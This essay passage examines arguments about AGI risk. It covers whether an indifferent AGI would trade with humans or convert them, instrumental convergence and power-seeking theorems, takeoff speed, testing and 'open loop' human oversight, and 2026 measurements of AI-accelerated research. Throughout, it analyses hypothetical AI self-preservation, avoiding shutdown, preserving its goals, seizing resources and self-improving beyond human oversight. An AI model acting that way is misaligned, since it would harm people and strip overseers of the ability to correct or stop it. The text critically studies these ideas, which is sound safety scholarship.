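The AGI is better than the person at both mining copper and designing chips. But in the time it takes to mine a kilogram of copper, the AGI could design two chips, while the person could design only a tenth of a chip in the time they take to mine a kilogram. Suppose they agree to swap one kilogram for one chip. In an hour, the person can mine ten kilograms and trade them for ten chips, instead of designing one chip. The AGI designs those ten chips in six minutes, whereas mining ten kilograms itself would have taken 12 minutes. It can use the six minutes it saves to design another ten chips.

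A completely selfish AGI would accept this deal if its only alternative were to ignore the person. A commenter whom others called Nesov pointed out that it might instead be able to convert the person into something more efficient. Suppose the AGI can turn the person, along with their food and farmland, into a machine that mines 30 kilograms an hour, net of what it uses to run. Each hour of the machine's work saves the AGI 36 minutes of mining, which is worth 60 chips. Trading with the person was worth 10 chips an hour, so the AGI gains an extra 50. If the conversion uses 1,000 chips, the AGI recovers them in 20 hours.

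Economists can normally ignore this possibility because an employer can't use the matter in a slow worker's body to build a faster worker. The only choices are to trade with people or leave them alone. Nesov thought this assumption was reasonable for present society but would fail for an indifferent AGI.

Another commenter added that dealing with slow-thinking humans also takes time. In the example, the AGI gains only six minutes from each hour that the person works. If it spent more than that negotiating, waiting and checking the copper, it would do better to mine its own.

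Even if the AGI never converts anybody, people may not earn enough from trade to live. Comparative advantage means only that they do better by trading than by not trading. If competition between miners pushed the price down to 0.2 chips a kilogram, an hour's work would earn two chips. That is still twice what a person could design alone, but it might not be enough to outbid the AGI for the land that grows the person's food.

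The commenter who thought that intelligence required empathy also argued that it would be stupid for an AGI to wipe humans out. Cooperating with humans is a positive-sum game, one in which both sides gain, and it could go on forever. The AGI would be giving that up for a modest short-term gain. When someone asked how much empathy the commenter had for an E. coli bacterium, the commenter said "zero", because nobody can play positive-sum games with E. coli.

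The others thought a superintelligence would be in much the same position with us. One asked why an AGI should cooperate with something that can do only what the AGI can already do itself. Another said an AGI that needed humans could simulate them with less energy than it takes to keep the human race alive. One reader found it humbling that their "complete submission and wholehearted support" would be worth less to an unfriendly AI than their spleen.

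The argument from patience also has its arithmetic backwards. The mining machine can run forever too, so converting the person brings an endless stream of gains rather than a single gain. The AGI is choosing between getting ten chips an hour forever and giving up 1,000 chips at the start to get 60 an hour forever. A patient AGI is more dangerous than one that cares only about the next ten hours, which would leave the person alone because the conversion wouldn't recover the 1,000 chips in that time.

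The same commenter suggested that an AGI might treat weaker beings well so that anything stronger would treat it well in turn. This is a better argument because it doesn't depend on people being useful. But the AGI would have to think that it might meet something stronger, and that the stronger being would reward it for having been kind to humans.

The argument so far assumes that the conversion takes few chips. If the AGI runs on power stations that people operate, and people will fight back, the conversion might take a billion chips instead of 1,000, and at 50 chips an hour the AGI would need over 2,000 years to recover them. So trade is a decent reason to expect an indifferent AGI to leave people alone while it is weak, but it becomes a poor reason once the AGI is strong enough to replace them.

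### Means to almost any end

The example also assumed that the AGI always wants more chips. It isn't obvious why an AGI that only wants to dance the Macarena would want more than it needs for that. Stephen Omohundro gave the classic answer in "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper in a conference volume that Goertzel co-edited. As Gallow summarises it, Omohundro argued that even if we know nothing about an AI's ultimate desires, we should expect it to want to survive, keep those desires, improve itself and acquire resources. The claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means is called instrumental convergence.

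The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) explained the reasoning with stock examples in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* A robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead, so a robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay alive. A machine that wants more paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from making it want fewer, since that would probably result in fewer paperclips. Bostrom applied this reasoning to an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of π. He wrote that in many situations it would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, including those humans are made of, and to eliminate potential threats, which might include humans.

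But an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. Gallow observed that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad wrote that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

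The scruples Thorstad describes can't restrain an AGI that is indifferent to people, because it has none. But such an AGI might still have the reason Gallow gives for not killing people. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or dismantling you for your atoms would only delay the milk.

Some people told Gallow that a superintelligence could get wealth and technology so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. He answered that a drawback is something the AI doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is assuming something about its desires. His answer is only partly right, because one drawback of trying to become a billionaire is the risk of failing, and that risk shrinks as you become more capable, whatever you want the money for.

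Thorstad also stressed that the amount of power an agent seeks matters. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly any try to take over the world. The coffee robot has to keep running until it delivers the coffee, but that requires far less than getting rid of everyone who could ever switch it off.

### Counting on a small graph

Alexander Turner and his co-authors tried to turn the informal argument into mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. A reward function is a rule that gives the agent points for each state it is in.

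A very small environment is enough to show how this works. An agent can press its own off switch, after which it stays off forever, or it can walk into a hallway. From the hallway it can go into room A or room B, and it stays forever in whichever room it picks. One of the three final states is worth three points a minute, another two and another one. The agent cares only about its average score in the long run, so it heads for the state worth three. There are six ways to hand out the points:

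| Off | Room A | Room B | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room B |

The agent avoids the off switch in four cases out of six only because there are two rooms and one way to be off. If the hallway led to nine rooms, the agent would avoid the switch in nine cases out of ten.

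Turner and colleagues defined the power of a position as, roughly, how well an agent can do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. An agent that is off averages two points a minute over the six cases. An agent in the hallway can pick the better of the two rooms, so it averages 16/6, or about 2.67. By this definition, an agent has more power in the hallway than when it is off.

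The theorem covers much larger graphs. It applies when one choice leads to a region that contains a copy of the region the other choice leads to, as the two rooms contain a copy of the single off state. In that case, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to the states favour the larger region as favour the smaller one.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions that there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the current state, and the agent plays perfectly. "Most" also means most rearrangements, each counted once, which leaves open the old question of how to weigh possible minds. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner explained that optimal agents "tend to" do something when doing it is optimal for most reward functions. That describes a list like the one above, but the AIs people build may all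 come from the same two or three rows.

Thorstad showed that the result depends heavily on which states you count. He replaced the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the small example, suppose Dreamland has three states, in which the agent counts sheep, goats or llamas. Three of the five states that might be worth the most are now in Dreamland, so the agent goes there in 60% of cases. With a big enough Dreamland, nearly every agent would go there.

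If that were right, we could make AIs safe by giving them enough kinds of animal to count. Thorstad had some sympathy for a more sensible response, that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between sheep and goats. But if so, the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. The real world does offer a running AI far more different futures than a switched-off one, but this supports the theorem only if the AI's goals distinguish between those futures.

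Thorstad's other main objection was that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell you how it will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a mugger. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, the vast majority of rearrangements favour some crime, but this hardly makes him more likely to have become a criminal. He thought a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity.

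This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the theorem to predict what values an AGI will have. It is much weaker against someone who has already assumed, perhaps because the training failed, that the AGI doesn't care about people. The gap in that person's argument is that Turner and colleagues proved something about keeping options open, and only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. The hallway example can't show such harm because the agent is alone in it.

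Turner later came to regret this work. On his blog, where he writes as TurnTrout, he joked that he was an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them, and he regretted spending thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking. He traced his mistake to the idea that reinforcement learning produces AIs that try to maximize reward. In practice, he wrote, reward mostly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and the trained network need not seek reward. If so, counting reward functions reveals very little about trained AIs.

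He still worried about the danger of people building AI agents and telling them to complete large projects. The proof was also correct. An AGI that did plan carefully for a distant goal would face choices like the one in the hallway, however it got that goal.

### What would an AGI with random desires do?

Gallow accepted, for the sake of argument, Bostrom's claims that a superintelligence will have desires and that, without careful design, we should treat those desires as random. He called the superintelligence Sia and assigned every way the world could turn out a number for how much she wants it. He assumed that these numbers all have the same average, are as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount, and are independent, so knowing how much Sia wants one outcome doesn't help predict how much she wants the others. He then asked what she would probably choose.

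If Sia has only two options, and their expected consequences differ, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. So if the options are to exterminate humanity or to take up gardening, the chance of extermination is 50%. With more options, the chance of any particular one can be much lower. Gallow proved only that with *n* options it is at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 12.5% for four options.

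With more than two options, or a series of decisions, he found three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. In Gallow's illustration, the most predictable of three acts has a 38% chance of being her choice, and the other two have 33% and 29%.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose she can keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees she will take *a*. There are three possible results, and she changes her desires only if the one where she does so is her favourite. If she is equally likely to favour each result, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
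- **Having more choices later.** Suppose there are five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize only if she likes it best, so she waits on the first day four times out of five.

An 80% chance isn't small, but Gallow doubted that these biases would favour killing people. Exterminating humanity might leave much to chance, because nobody can be sure how people would respond. A future without people might also offer *fewer* choices, since other agents keep forcing you to make decisions. He found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, which make up most of Bostrom's list. He also warned that a bias can make something more likely without making it likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't at all likely to say either. He concluded that the biases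 give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. She will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. Gallow uses the example to show that wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive.

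The example also makes his assumptions look doubtful. Sia plays because her desires for the outcomes are unrelated, so dying in the second round is as likely to be her favourite result as any other. An AGI with a project would presumably prefer all the outcomes in which it survives long enough to finish it. In general, an agent should value nearly identical outcomes about equally. A paperclip maker, for example, won't value a world with a million paperclips very differently from one with a million and one.

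In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a forum discussion of his draft, Gallow replied to this kind of criticism that he had used the most natural way of assigning probabilities he could think of, and asked which one his critics would use if his was wrong. That is a reasonable question for anyone who says that "most" goals lead to power-seeking.

Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author disputed even that in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argued that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. They may be right about rationality, but a machine that chooses whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips will still refuse to become one that doesn't make them.

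### How much power is within reach?

Tarsney defended a limited version of instrumental convergence that doesn't depend on counting rooms. If one option lets an agent do everything another option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival is nearly always such an option, because an AI that stays on can do nothing, which leads to roughly the same future as switching itself off, but it can also do other things.

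Most real choices, though, create some possibilities and remove others, so it may not be clear which choice gives more power. In a ten-outcome version of an example by Tarsney, an AI has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. An AI that hates one outcome and is happy with all the others should take the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of being satisfied instead of 92%. An AI that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting what it wants instead of 11%. Nobody can say which of these AIs is seeking power without knowing what they want.

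This difficulty disappears as an AI gets close to *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, because having that power is better for almost every goal than almost any other position. Tarsney concluded that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless they could already expect something very good without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. If future AIs live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have nothing like absolute power, he thought instrumental convergence might be of little use for predicting how they will behave.

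Even absolute power doesn't have to leave anyone worse off. Tarsney imagined friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could have any topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody minds. But people wouldn't defer to an AGI that wanted their farmland, and an AGI with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would always have a use for more land. While people could still fight it or unplug it, it would risk losing everything by attacking them. Once they couldn't, the AGI wouldn't need to dislike them to take the land, and without farmland they would starve.

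## How much depends on a sudden takeoff?

An AGI that people can still unplug has a reason to leave them alone, so a lot depends on how long they keep that ability. Suppose an AGI takes ten years to get from a small child's intelligence to far beyond any adult's. If its goals are slightly wrong, people might notice in the second year, change something, and see in the third year whether the change worked. If the AGI gets there in a weekend, they don't have time to correct a mistake. Goertzel's plan to study early systems therefore depends on a slow takeoff.

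Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but couldn't put odds on it. He thought one was very unlikely, though, until an AGI had "very obviously demonstrated" the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that level to be somewhat gradual. If he was right about both, an AGI toddler would be safe to run, and people would get plenty of warning before anyone built something more dangerous.

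He gave no argument for either prediction, and the one about human-level intelligence has a gap, because an AGI only has to be good at AI research to improve itself. An AGI that was a superb programmer might be very bad at running a shop or noticing that someone is lying, and people could still be arguing about whether it was really intelligent when it began to redesign itself.

Skill at AI research wouldn't guarantee a takeoff, though. Each improvement makes the AGI better at finding the next one, but the next one may also be harder to find. A commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread expected an AGI to make some big software gains early, while easy ones remained, and then slow down. This commenter thought only extra hardware could produce exponential growth, which would mean giving the AGI control of electronics factories. Another commenter, also without data, had the opposite impression,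 that self-improvement would do little of interest until it had gone through many rounds.

### Hanson's other takeoff

Robin Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky about takeoffs on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself, while Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and spread. Goertzel's post listed Hanson, along with Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among the people who knew the institute's views well and didn't accept the Scary Idea. Hanson confirmed this in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, though his own forecast wasn't very comforting.

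Hanson was "pretty skeptical" that one unnoticed machine in a basement would take over a world like ours within a month. He also doubted the institute's remedy, a provably friendly design. Even if such a takeoff were coming, he thought there was only a remote chance that the machine's creators could use such a design to greatly constrain it. He thought it even less likely that the design would come from a small team that kept its work secret for fear of helping reckless rivals.

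But he thought it pretty likely that growth in the world economy would speed up "greatly and suddenly", that greater intelligence would contribute to this, and that most future intelligence would be in machines. He also thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures whose values differ from ours and who do things we dislike. He wrote that "in this sense" he saw a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely.

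Hanson therefore accepted part of the conclusion of Goertzel's reconstructed argument, that powerful machines with values unlike ours will probably arrive fast. In his version, the harm comes from competition, and it requires neither a lone machine rewriting itself nor a mistake in the machine's goals. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two groups of AIs start with equal wealth. One group cares about humans and spends some of its income on them, so its wealth doubles every 1.1 months, while the other group's doubles every month. After five years, the caring group has only about 2% of the total. A proof that some particular AGI is friendly wouldn't prevent this, because the other AIs would still outgrow it.

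The same example shows why Hanson's forecast isn't the Scary Idea. After more than 50 doublings, 2% of the total would be vastly more than the whole world owns today, and humans might live very well on a small part of it. They might also lose everything to the AIs that don't care about them, but Hanson predicted only behaviour we would dislike, which is far short of extinction.

He saw little point in trying to coordinate "anytime soon" to prevent that outcome. Like Goertzel, he thought it would be acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'. He also thought that setting up a world government to prevent such a change would be riskier overall than letting it happen. This part of his reply depends on how bad the new values would be. Readers will probably agree with him if they expect those values to resemble ours about as closely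 as ours resemble the Romans', but they might prefer the risks of a world government if they expect Yudkowsky's mind without boredom.

Hanson's forecast is also a problem for Goertzel's plan, though the two men were mostly on the same side. If the world economy doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as big after a year. No machine would have to be more than a few weeks ahead of its rivals, so this wouldn't be a local takeoff, but a planned decade of research on early AGIs would be badly out of date within months. Goertzel needed AGIs to improve slowly compared with people, and Hanson's doubts about the basement scenario only give a reason to think that no AGI will improve much faster than other machines.

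### Is it safe to run a test?

The commenters in the *Ben Goertzel* thread who compared AGI to buggy software faced the obvious objection that programmers find bugs by testing. One of them agreed that testing was essential for ordinary programs, since even their own small programs usually failed the first time. But the commenter argued that an AGI capable of a takeoff might take off during the test, so people would have to find any mistake in its goals without running it. Someone replied, "That just sounds crazy to me", and asked whether the people who believed this were actual programmers.

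The first commenter then said that testing each component on its own might well be safe and would certainly help, but that they wouldn't trust a program that had passed only that kind of test. If running the whole program was too dangerous, a rigorous proof was the only other way they could think of to show that it was friendly. They couldn't find anywhere that the institute had demanded a proof before any test run, but thought the demand followed from the premises.

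Their opponent, another commenter, answered that life is dangerous and asked whether testing was *more* dangerous than not testing. The commenter also thought that people who could build an intelligent machine could build a way to restrain it during tests. While a careful team looked for its proof, the commenter expected, another team would get a machine working, and it would then no longer matter whether the careful team's machine was friendly.

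The case against testing is sound if the system being tested might take off. But it doesn't establish which systems might, and the answer presumably changes as they improve. Hardly anyone would worry about switching on a program with the abilities of a two-year-old, but one nearly as good as the best human AI researchers is much more worrying. By then, a team used to testing everything might not want to stop. Goertzel's plan requires only that the early tests be safe, at least until humanity decides whether to build something capable of a takeoff.

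The worry about rival teams applies even if tests are dangerous. One commenter thought the relation between risk and rigour was U-shaped, because too little rigour ensures disaster and too much ensures that a less rigorous project finishes first. The commenter complained that arguments for the institute's approach had completely ignored how long it would take.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that an AGI built today has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, and that each year of safety work by a careful team halves this chance for its own AGI. Each year, there is also a 20% chance that a careless team finishes first, with an AGI that still has the full 60% risk. After *t* years of preparation, the total risk is:

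risk = 0.6 × (1 − 0.8^t) + 0.8^t × 0.6 × 0.5^t

The left-hand part is the risk from the careless team, and the rest is the risk from the careful one.

| Years of preparation | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 54% |

With these numbers, the careful team should stop preparing after about two years, though its own AGI would still have a 15% chance of causing a disaster. If the careless team has only a 2% chance of finishing each year, the best time to stop is after about five years, and the total risk is about 7%. The race is therefore a good argument against waiting indefinitely for a proof. It is also a good argument for slowing the other team down, which in this example reduces the danger far more than choosing the best time to stop.

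The commenter who warned that the least cautious of several self-improving AGIs would win also used the point to argue for secrecy. A self-improving AI with no rivals can take its time checking each successor's values, but it may soon have rivals if its creators publish the code or somebody steals it. This is awkward for Goertzel, whose project was open source. Someone replied that the companies and government agencies most likely to be involved published little about their work anyway, so nobody outside knew what precautions they took.

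### Keeping people in the loop

One commenter in the thread proposed a compromise between full speed and no AGI at all. An AI could help design better versions of itself, but it would hand each design to its human researchers instead of running it. The commenter called this an open loop, with the slogan "Open loop until we have a proof." Closing the loop would mean letting the AI run its own improvements, and perhaps giving it control of the factories that make its hardware.

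The plan was to use a few dozen AIs, somewhat cleverer than the cleverest people but not guaranteed to be friendly, to design a provably friendly one. Humans would check the proof before anyone built the new AI. The commenter thought that if a few dozen smart people could solve the problem within a few decades, these AIs could do it in a year or so. The commenter also argued that such a project might stay a year ahead of a reckless one, while a team that refused to build any AGI without a proof probably couldn't. If so, the plan would be the safer of the two cautious approaches.

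This depends on two guesses about takeoffs. The commenter was reasonably confident that a closed loop couldn't cause one until the AI was well past the highest human level, and that closing the loop wouldn't speed up progress much before then. If the second guess is wrong, keeping the loop open is a big disadvantage. For example, if an AI takes a day to design an improvement and people take 30 days to check it, the open loop gets through about 12 improvements a year and the closed one 365, so a rival who skips the checking will soon be ahead.

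Other readers asked how anyone would limit the AIs' intelligence, or make sure that they didn't close the loop themselves. The commenter had no idea how to limit AIs that other people might build in secret. Someone else offered a story in which Yudkowsky copies his own brain into a computer. His supporters run millions of copies at 1,000 times his normal speed, and the copies improve their own code by trial and error until they produce a singularity in a week. A week at that speed is about 19 years of thinking for each copy. The commenter found the story "laughably overoptimistic", but asked why you wouldn't have the copies design a friendly AI first. The answer was that people die every day, and that someone with worse intentions might be running copies too.

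The compromise would suit Goertzel better than the institute, since it starts with building AGIs that nobody has proved safe. It also requires people to agree on when the loop is closed. In 2010, closing the loop probably looked like a single decision, but AI companies have since been handing over the work gradually.

### What AI does for AI research in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public be able to see how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide up their computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure made headlines, including Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic based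 the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work.

The share of research work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is startling, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if the work Claude leads is less useful.

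METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

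The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not be typical of research. Outsiders also can't check the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, and that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

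Google has given mixed evidence on whether AI is accelerating its AI research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, states in one heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and in another that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explained the term as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors.

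Both could be true. If research gets harder every year, AI might be helping a great deal just to keep progress at its usual pace. Things may also have changed since the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a grand name for good coding tools. The report is better evidence about speed than the interview, because it formally assessed that question, but both say that AI is now helping to build its successors.

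None of this is a hard takeoff, but it is hard to say how far away one is, because a single doubling in the pace of research doesn't show whether later ones will take more time, less time or the same. Suppose METR's estimate is exactly right and the pace of Anthropic's research doubled in a year. If a hard takeoff means making what used to be ten years of progress in one month, research must go 120 times as fast as it did before that doubling, which requires about six more doublings. If each takes a year, they will take six years. If each takes half as long as the one before, they will take just under 12 months, and if each takes twice as long, 126 years.

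METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, which counts against the slowest pattern, at least for now. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the result as a sign that time is running out. He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also noted that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, so they weren't simply confirming their expectations. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a forecast based on a single doubling depends almost entirely on whether there are any.

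METR was less worried about existing systems. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

So far, events have matched Goertzel and Hanson's expectations better than those of people who feared a leap on the first run. The speed-up has taken months and happened inside large companies with a lot of computing power, and people have had time to measure it. This is decent evidence that early systems don't take off as soon as they are switched on, but weak evidence about later ones, since an AI that was better than people at AI research might improve itself much faster. Some development also still happens out of public view. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only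 at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration became clear only with the companies' unreleased models.

The race that worried the commenters is also under way. While METR was still doing its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, according to *Research group* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Altoona Mirror. His own company was speeding up at the time. The Decoder described an Anthropic scenario in which AI improves itself without people and only the supply of computing power limits the pace, much as the 2010 commenter who mentioned factories had supposed. Anthropic worried that, in this scenario, rare faults in the AIs' goals could become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control.

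Some people at the companies now want something close to the open loop. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", because of uncertainty about alignment. He was responding to a proposal by his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, that each company promise not to take its models past an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

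This is far less than the world government Hanson feared. It is also less than the 2010 commenter asked for, since a company could pass each limit without proving anything. It would also be easy to break. If Claude's share of the research keeps growing, people could keep approving every step long after they could no longer tell whether the steps were safe.

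## Who has to prove what before AGI is built?

People have to decide whether to take a step in AI research even if neither those who call it dangerous nor those who call it safe have proof. Suppose you're 95% sure that a wild mushroom you picked is edible, and a friend says it's probably poisonous. The friend has the burden of showing that it's probably poisonous, so you can reject the claim if they have no evidence. But you still shouldn't eat the mushroom, because you have the burden of showing that it's safe enough to eat, and being 95% sure doesn't meet that burden.

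Goertzel argued mainly about the first burden, and his critics mainly about the second. In the 2010 post, Goertzel wrote that pointing out a scary possibility was "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". A commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread called this distinction "just wrong", because likely and merely possible events differ only in their probability, and even a low probability matters if the outcome is the end of humanity. The commenter took the Scary Idea to be that the stakes are so high that "unlikely" isn't good enough. But Goertzel had rejected a different claim, which included the words "highly likely".

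Another commenter at first accused Goertzel of an elementary error: ignoring expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. After reading the whole post, the commenter mostly withdrew the accusation, having decided that Goertzel was replying to people who ignored expected value themselves.

Goertzel addressed the second burden by arguing that the human race wouldn't voluntarily stop developing technology, that AGI might be our best hope of surviving the century, and that "we just need to accept the risk". But he never said how much risk he would accept, or what evidence would make him stop.

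Goertzel made a related point with a joke that an alien race might be watching us, waiting until we reach an IQ of 333 to swoop down and eat us, or merge with us. No formal proof can rule this out and nobody can estimate the odds, and he asked whether it was more outlandish than the Scary Idea.

This argument works against anyone who wants a proof that nothing bad will ever follow from building AGI. But a builder could offer a more modest guarantee, just as an engineer can show that a bridge will carry its traffic without ruling out meteorites. The comparison with the Scary Idea is less fair, because the aliens might equally eat us for *failing* to reach 333, so they give us no reason to prefer either course. The institute's supporters had at least described how building an AGI could go wrong. Their account doesn't make disaster likely, but no one has given a similar account for the aliens.

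### Did Bostrom reject the Scary Idea?

Goertzel also pointed to informed peers who didn't accept the Scary Idea, naming Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil. He cited nothing by Kurzweil, but in a 2015 review he described Kurzweil as expecting advanced technology to become part of us, which is at least a very different future from the one in the Scary Idea.

When a commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread asked for a reference, someone suggested Bostrom's 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which warns about AGIs with the wrong goals. The reply was that Goertzel urged caution too. The question was whether Bostrom thought that projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race unless a theory of Friendliness came first. Bostrom doesn't claim this in the paper. He concludes, much as Goertzel might have, that developing superintelligence as soon as possible, but with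 great care, seemed to minimize the overall risk, partly because superintelligence could protect people from other dangerous technologies.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is much gloomier. In his review, Goertzel called its argument a more rigorous and sober version of the Scary Idea, though no stronger than the institute's. He complained that Bostrom's choice of topics, and chapter titles such as "Is the default outcome doom?", implied that AGIs built by ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone, though Bostrom never quite wrote this. Yet earlier in the review, Goertzel had described Bostrom as thinking that superintelligence was "very likely" to lead to something like extermination unless very particular conditions were met.

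In that chapter, Bostrom calls existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome. This is stronger than "possible" and weaker than "highly likely", so Goertzel could reasonably be unsure how to classify him. Goertzel's claim about Bostrom was probably right in 2010, but by 2015 Goertzel was treating him as one of the idea's main advocates.

Goertzel's appeal to peers was not very strong evidence, because people who studied the institute's views closely and accepted them tended to become its staff or supporters, and he counted only the others. The appeal is also relevant only to the first burden, since someone can doubt that AGI will probably kill everyone and still think that nobody should build it yet.

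### From "likely" to "even 1%"

A couple of days into the *Ben Goertzel* thread, a reader noticed that most participants were shifting to a weaker claim, that disaster might be unlikely but would be so devastating that people should care a lot about it. The reader found this claim "less unreasonable and more defensible". Goertzel had complained about the same shift among commenters on his blog.

Retreating to a weaker claim is fine if you admit it, and a small risk might be enough to show that Goertzel shouldn't go ahead.

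The commenter who had called Goertzel's distinction wrong tried to show with a sum how little risk was enough. The units were "utilons", imaginary units of value. Stopping to work on a theory of Friendliness is worth 0, continuing to develop AI is worth 1 if it goes well, and the end of humanity is worth −1,000,000. With a 1% chance of disaster, the expected value of continuing is:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9,999

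The commenter then supposed that Goertzel gave the Scary Idea only a 1% chance of being right. This cuts the chance of disaster to one in 10,000, but the expected value of continuing is still about −99. With these values, it is negative at any risk above roughly one in a million.

The answer depends almost entirely on the values the commenter chose. Another reader thought the 1% was 100 to 1,000 times too high, and someone else thought the million was 1,000 to 10,000 times too low. Nobody could show that any of them was wrong. Assigning zero to stopping is also a problem, because it assumes that a delay does no harm and prevents the disaster. A reader objected that the calculation left out large harms from delay, and that you have to ask whether your delay "will actually decrease the chance of an unfriendly AGI".

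### What a year's delay costs

You can count lives instead of utilons. A commenter in the thread put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day. If AGI would end all death, delaying it by a year would mean 150,000 × 365, or about 55 million, more deaths. A 1% chance of killing all 6.9 billion people alive in 2010 amounts to 69 million expected deaths, as many as occur in 460 days. By this count, it's worth waiting up to about 15 months to remove a 1% risk.

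| Risk that waiting removes | Expected lives saved | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 million | 46 days |
| 1% | 69 million | 15 months |
| 10% | 690 million | 12.6 years |
| 90% | 6.2 billion | 113 years |

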